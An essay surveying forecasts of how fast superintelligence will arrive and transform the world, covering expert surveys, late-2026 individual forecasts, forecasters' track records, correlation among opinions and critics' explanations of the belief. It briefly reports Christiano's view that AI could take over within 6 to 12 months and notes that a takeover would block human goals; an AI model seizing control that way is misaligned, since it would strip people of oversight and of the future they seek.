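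An AI can't achieve some goals on a person's behalf. A superintelligence could cure a climber's bad knee and forecast the weather perfectly, but if the goal is to have climbed the mountain, the climber still has to climb it. Forgiveness has to come from the person who was hurt. Some goals also take a fixed amount of time, such as having a forty-year friendship. If people count such goals among their ultimate goals, superintelligence can at best remove the obstacles to them.

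People might also run out of new things to enjoy. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky tries to show that a mind with infinite time could have infinite fun, without each further bit of fun needing exponentially more computing power. If each one doubled the power needed, the 44 doublings between today's energy use and the Sun's whole output would allow only 44 more. He also answers the worry that fun made of simple repeated operations must be dull. He imagines a woman, Carol, carrying out one by one the computations of a superintelligence that is enjoying itself. The mind she is running would not be bored, even though Carol soon would be.

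No amount of invention could give everyone high status. Of eight billion people, only 80 million can be in the top 1%. If everyone's wealth grew a thousandfold, their ranks would stay the same. Someone who wants to be admired more than their neighbours can succeed only if the neighbours are admired less.

Societies can soften competition for status by having more ways to win. A town with a hundred contests might have a hundred champions, each of whom can care most about the contest they won. AI could also supply virtual rivals who always lose, though many people would find little satisfaction in beating them. Or it could offer to remove the desire for status. Some people would gladly accept, which would solve the problem for them, but those who refused would still be competing for the same few places at the top.

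## Who expects a fast transition, and what their agreement shows

Few people will check growth models or solar-panel designs for themselves. Most will rely on what well-informed people believe, and by late 2026 many of those people expected superintelligence within a few years. Their agreement is mostly evidence about AI research. Hardly anyone has asked them how long superintelligence would then take to end ageing or make everyone rich.

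### What the surveys asked

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to about 550 people, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an AI existed that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to estimate the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within the next two years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for 30 years.

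| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

People who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI were the most confident and the most likely to reply. They made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. For the 30-year question, the average of the four groups' medians is about 70% when weighted by number of replies and 62% when weighted by number of people invited. In every group, though, the median respondent thought a two-year transition unlikely.

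AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in October 2023. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question presented an argument for a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Just over half of those who answered gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third called it likely.

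AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept the questions nearly identical to those of earlier rounds. In the 2016 round, the median researcher saw a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of matching them, and a 20% chance that technological progress would become about ten times faster in the same period. Researchers may have considered the faster progress more likely because huge numbers of ordinary AGIs could speed up progress that much without superintelligence. Of all these questions, the ones about technological progress come closest to covering the second stretch of time, from superintelligence to humanity's goals, but they ask only how fast technology advances, not whether anyone builds it or can afford it.

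The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and even odds that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. If a change of wording can move the median by 69 years, we can't use the survey to judge whether a transition would take two years or ten.

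The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. The panel's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

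The panel also rated AI's likely effect on the world by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 35% to an effect at least as important as agriculture's. That is surprisingly high, since they gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (25% assuming it arrives this century). They seem to think that AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

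In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier report on the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected its reading of one question, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked people to predict the panel's own later judgement, but the institute had first presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. The two can differ greatly, since someone who predicts that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid might be almost certain that it won't be.

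Interviews give less precise results but show people's reasons. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities. Many considered automating AI research the field's most urgent risk, but the researchers disagreed on whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### The forecasts of late 2026

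Individual forecasters now predict much earlier dates than these surveys found. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published new dates for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They use the term for an AI system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timeline, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

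Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations gave dates for the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also restricted their existing model to simulated histories that matched METR's finding at Anthropic, and got a median of February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November 2026. They couldn't confidently explain the error, which is a reason to be cautious about the model's new dates.

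Christiano's change was more striking, because he had argued for years that AI would transform the world gradually. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

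Two founders of Google DeepMind have forecast when AGI, an earlier milestone than superintelligence, will arrive. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg saw a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. His standard for AGI is more demanding, and he has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. A system that passed would have matched Einstein's work, so an AI that met Hassabis's standard would already have completed part of the step from Minimal AGI to superintelligence.

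Anthropic compared its staff's expectations with the public's in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, versus 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how fast they expected it to improve.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a well-known scenario. In the version where people keep control of AI, humanity begins settling space at the end of the 2020s or in the early 2030s. According to the introduction, the whole scenario should be read as faster than about 80% of the futures its authors expect.

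| Who | Forecast | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best AI researchers, probably in 2027 | AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, 35–65% before 2028 | Superintelligence |
| Christiano | Potential AI takeover within 6–12 months | Superintelligence and control of the world |
| Legg | Minimal AGI, 65% before 2028 | Reaching human level |
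| Hassabis | AGI within two to three years | Reaching the level of the best humans |
| Anthropic's staff | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Science |
| *AI 2027* | First settlement of space around 2030 | The world outside |

Only the last row is about one of the proposed ultimate goals, and it comes from a scenario its authors consider unusually fast. An AI takeover would also change the world, but it would probably prevent people from reaching their goals.

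### Who has been right so far

People who expected rapid progress in AI have a better record than their critics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Someone who trusted both groups equally before the result should now trust the AI experts about 3.7 times as much (8.6 / 2.3). That is a modest gain, and the AI experts also thought the result very unlikely.

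Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but AI did so in less than two years.

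Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted for the next six months typically happened in six to eighteen months. If the same correction applied to longer forecasts, Hassabis's estimate of two to three years would become two to nine years.

Kokotajlo has the best-known individual forecasting record. Williams notes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their later scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this projection applies the pace of the scenario's earlier events to later ones that had not yet happened.

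Other scorecards are less favorable. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the olympiad medal prediction had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then. The site looks for the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to be wrong than careful ones.

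The most relevant failed prediction is Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists. In 2016, he said hospitals should stop training them because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Hinton understood neural networks as well as almost anyone. But radiologists do much more than read scans, and hospitals were slow to change, so radiologists still had jobs in 2021 and long afterwards.

People who expected fast progress in AI have been right so far, and so have those who expected the rest of the economy to change slowly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. But most forecasters, including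 Todd, correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now.

### How many opinions are there?

A hundred forecasters who all rely on the same evidence are worth far fewer than a hundred separate opinions. Suppose n people make forecasts with errors of similar size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

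effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about nine. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about two.

Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of superintelligence, but it must be high. The AI Futures Project calls METR's work at Anthropic the biggest reason for its new dates, and Mowshowitz describes many other people revising theirs in response to the same work. If the acceleration turns out to be 1.3-fold, which METR said would not surprise it, most of these forecasts will have been too early for the same reason. Mowshowitz complains that the companies had already said much of this and that people should have changed their minds months earlier. Even if he is right, the November revisions together should count as little more than one new piece of evidence.

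Company staff have evidence that others lack. They use unreleased models every day and can see which research projects are working. METR's result depended on such models, and the companies' leaders have made relatively accurate short-term forecasts, as we would expect if inside knowledge helps. Inside knowledge is most useful for predicting the next year of AI research. An engineer at Anthropic has no special knowledge of how long it takes to build a copper refinery or run a clinical trial in elderly patients.

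Self-selection makes the staff's agreement harder to interpret. People who expect superintelligence soon have a strong reason to join a company building it, and those who think the idea absurd may prefer to work elsewhere. The 91% in Anthropic's poll therefore partly reflects who applies for jobs there. This is less of a problem for the 2023 survey of AI authors, because most groups replied at similar rates. Those authors were also much less confident of a rapid transition, though they answered before the next three years of progress.

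Companies also benefit when investors and recruits believe their product will soon transform the world. But many of their employees warn that it could kill everyone, which is unlikely to help sales and invites regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen has suggested that some executives want regulation because it would keep out new competitors. People can find a motive for almost any statement about AI, so it's more useful to check whether the forecasts came true. By that test, commercial interest seems to have made leaders' short-term predictions somewhat too early, but the predictions still have some value.

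Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the insiders are wrong even about AI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He calls the hope that AI will solve the problem by improving itself an old trope of Silicon Valley futurists, going back to Good's article. METR's findings, which came after his September article, make the feedback loop harder to dismiss as a trope. But they don't show that it leads to superintelligence, so his point that crucial inventions may be missing still stands.

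Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics" disagree mostly about how technology has changed history and how far ahead anyone can predict it, rather than about technical matters. They therefore want to broaden what counts as expertise. Their view fits the second stretch well, since historians of electricity, drug regulators and mining engineers know things about it that AI researchers don't. It fits the first stretch less well, because people can measure whether AI research speeds up when AI does it, and METR has started to.

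### Alchemists and prophets

Some critics explain the belief by its appeal. In a 2016 talk subtitled *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski granted that the arguments for superintelligence were hard to refute one by one, but suggested also looking at them from outside. He argued that if people in robes came to the door with a careful case that a spaceship was about to collect them, most of us would take more notice of the robes than of the reasoning. He thought the idea attracted clever people because it implied that intelligence was the most powerful force in the universe and that saving the world was a job for programmers.

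Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) treats the hope of a perfect future through AI as one of several fantasies held by technology billionaires. Farrell's review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), compares this hope with alchemy. Alchemists promised endless wealth and endless life, and the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II spent a fortune on their search for the Philosopher's Stone. The same two promises, abundance and the end of ageing, are now the leading candidates for what superintelligence would deliver.

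People who hold this belief have also confidently predicted dates. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and inferred a general law of accelerating progress. By 1909 he expected the curve to become "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025. They also discuss Kurzweil, who replied "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists. He extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence.

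The usual reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. People wanted to fly for thousands of years, but the age of that wish was not evidence that aeroplanes were impossible. Even the alchemists were right that another metal could be turned into gold, though it took centuries longer than they had promised. In 1980 physicists made a little gold from bismuth in a particle accelerator, at a cost vastly greater than the gold was worth.

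Psychological bias could explain doubts about a fast transition as well as belief in one. The belief that life will go on much as before is comforting, and in 2022 forecasters may have found an AI winning an olympiad medal too much like science fiction to take seriously. Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for the views of Yudkowsky, who at first hoped for paradise but came to expect extinction. Critics can answer that his views still resemble religious belief, since many religions promise both heaven and the end of the world.

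The reply is a better defense of the arguments for a fast transition than of the agreement as evidence for one. Suppose the idea of a fast transition is so attractive that 60% of people in some community would believe it if it were true and 50% would believe it if it were false. Learning that a member believes it should then hardly change anyone's mind, because members are only 1.2 times as likely to believe it if it is true. Calculations about r or the energy payback time of solar film are as good as their assumptions, no matter who finds them exciting. The critics therefore give us a reason to rely less on how many people expect a fast transition and more on checking their work.

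### Right about the direction

Williams tries to combine respect for the record with doubt about the conclusion, a position he calls "responsible AI scepticism". His responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving fast and sees no reason why machines couldn't do anything a human mind can. Such a sceptic doesn't dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete or predict that progress will soon stall.

He starts from the fact that extraordinary things rarely happen. Believers in imminent superintelligence expect the largest and fastest change in human history within the next few years, so they need unusually strong evidence. If someone gives the claim a 1% chance and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the chance rises to only about 17%. But the initial chance is hard to choose. Someone who begins at 10%, because farming and industry have already transformed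 the world, would reach about 69% with the same evidence.

Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to accept that the believers might be right, and governments should take that possibility very seriously. He also thinks even the strongest of these arguments show only that the believers are wrong about speed and scale. AI may improve itself more slowly, become superhuman less evenly and change the world more gradually, but it would still move in the direction they expect.

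It is much easier to agree that AI will speed up discovery than to agree on how much. In OpenAI's survey of scientists, nearly all respondents expected discovery to come sooner with AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the question was about a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so both nine years and nine months would count as sooner.

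For many decisions, knowing the direction of change is enough. A government that expects superintelligence within 30 years already has good reasons to fund safety research and plan how to share the benefits. But the claim that superintelligence would reach humanity's goals within years is mainly about speed. If ageing ends in 50 years rather than five, believers will have been right about the direction, yet most people now over 40 will not live to see it.
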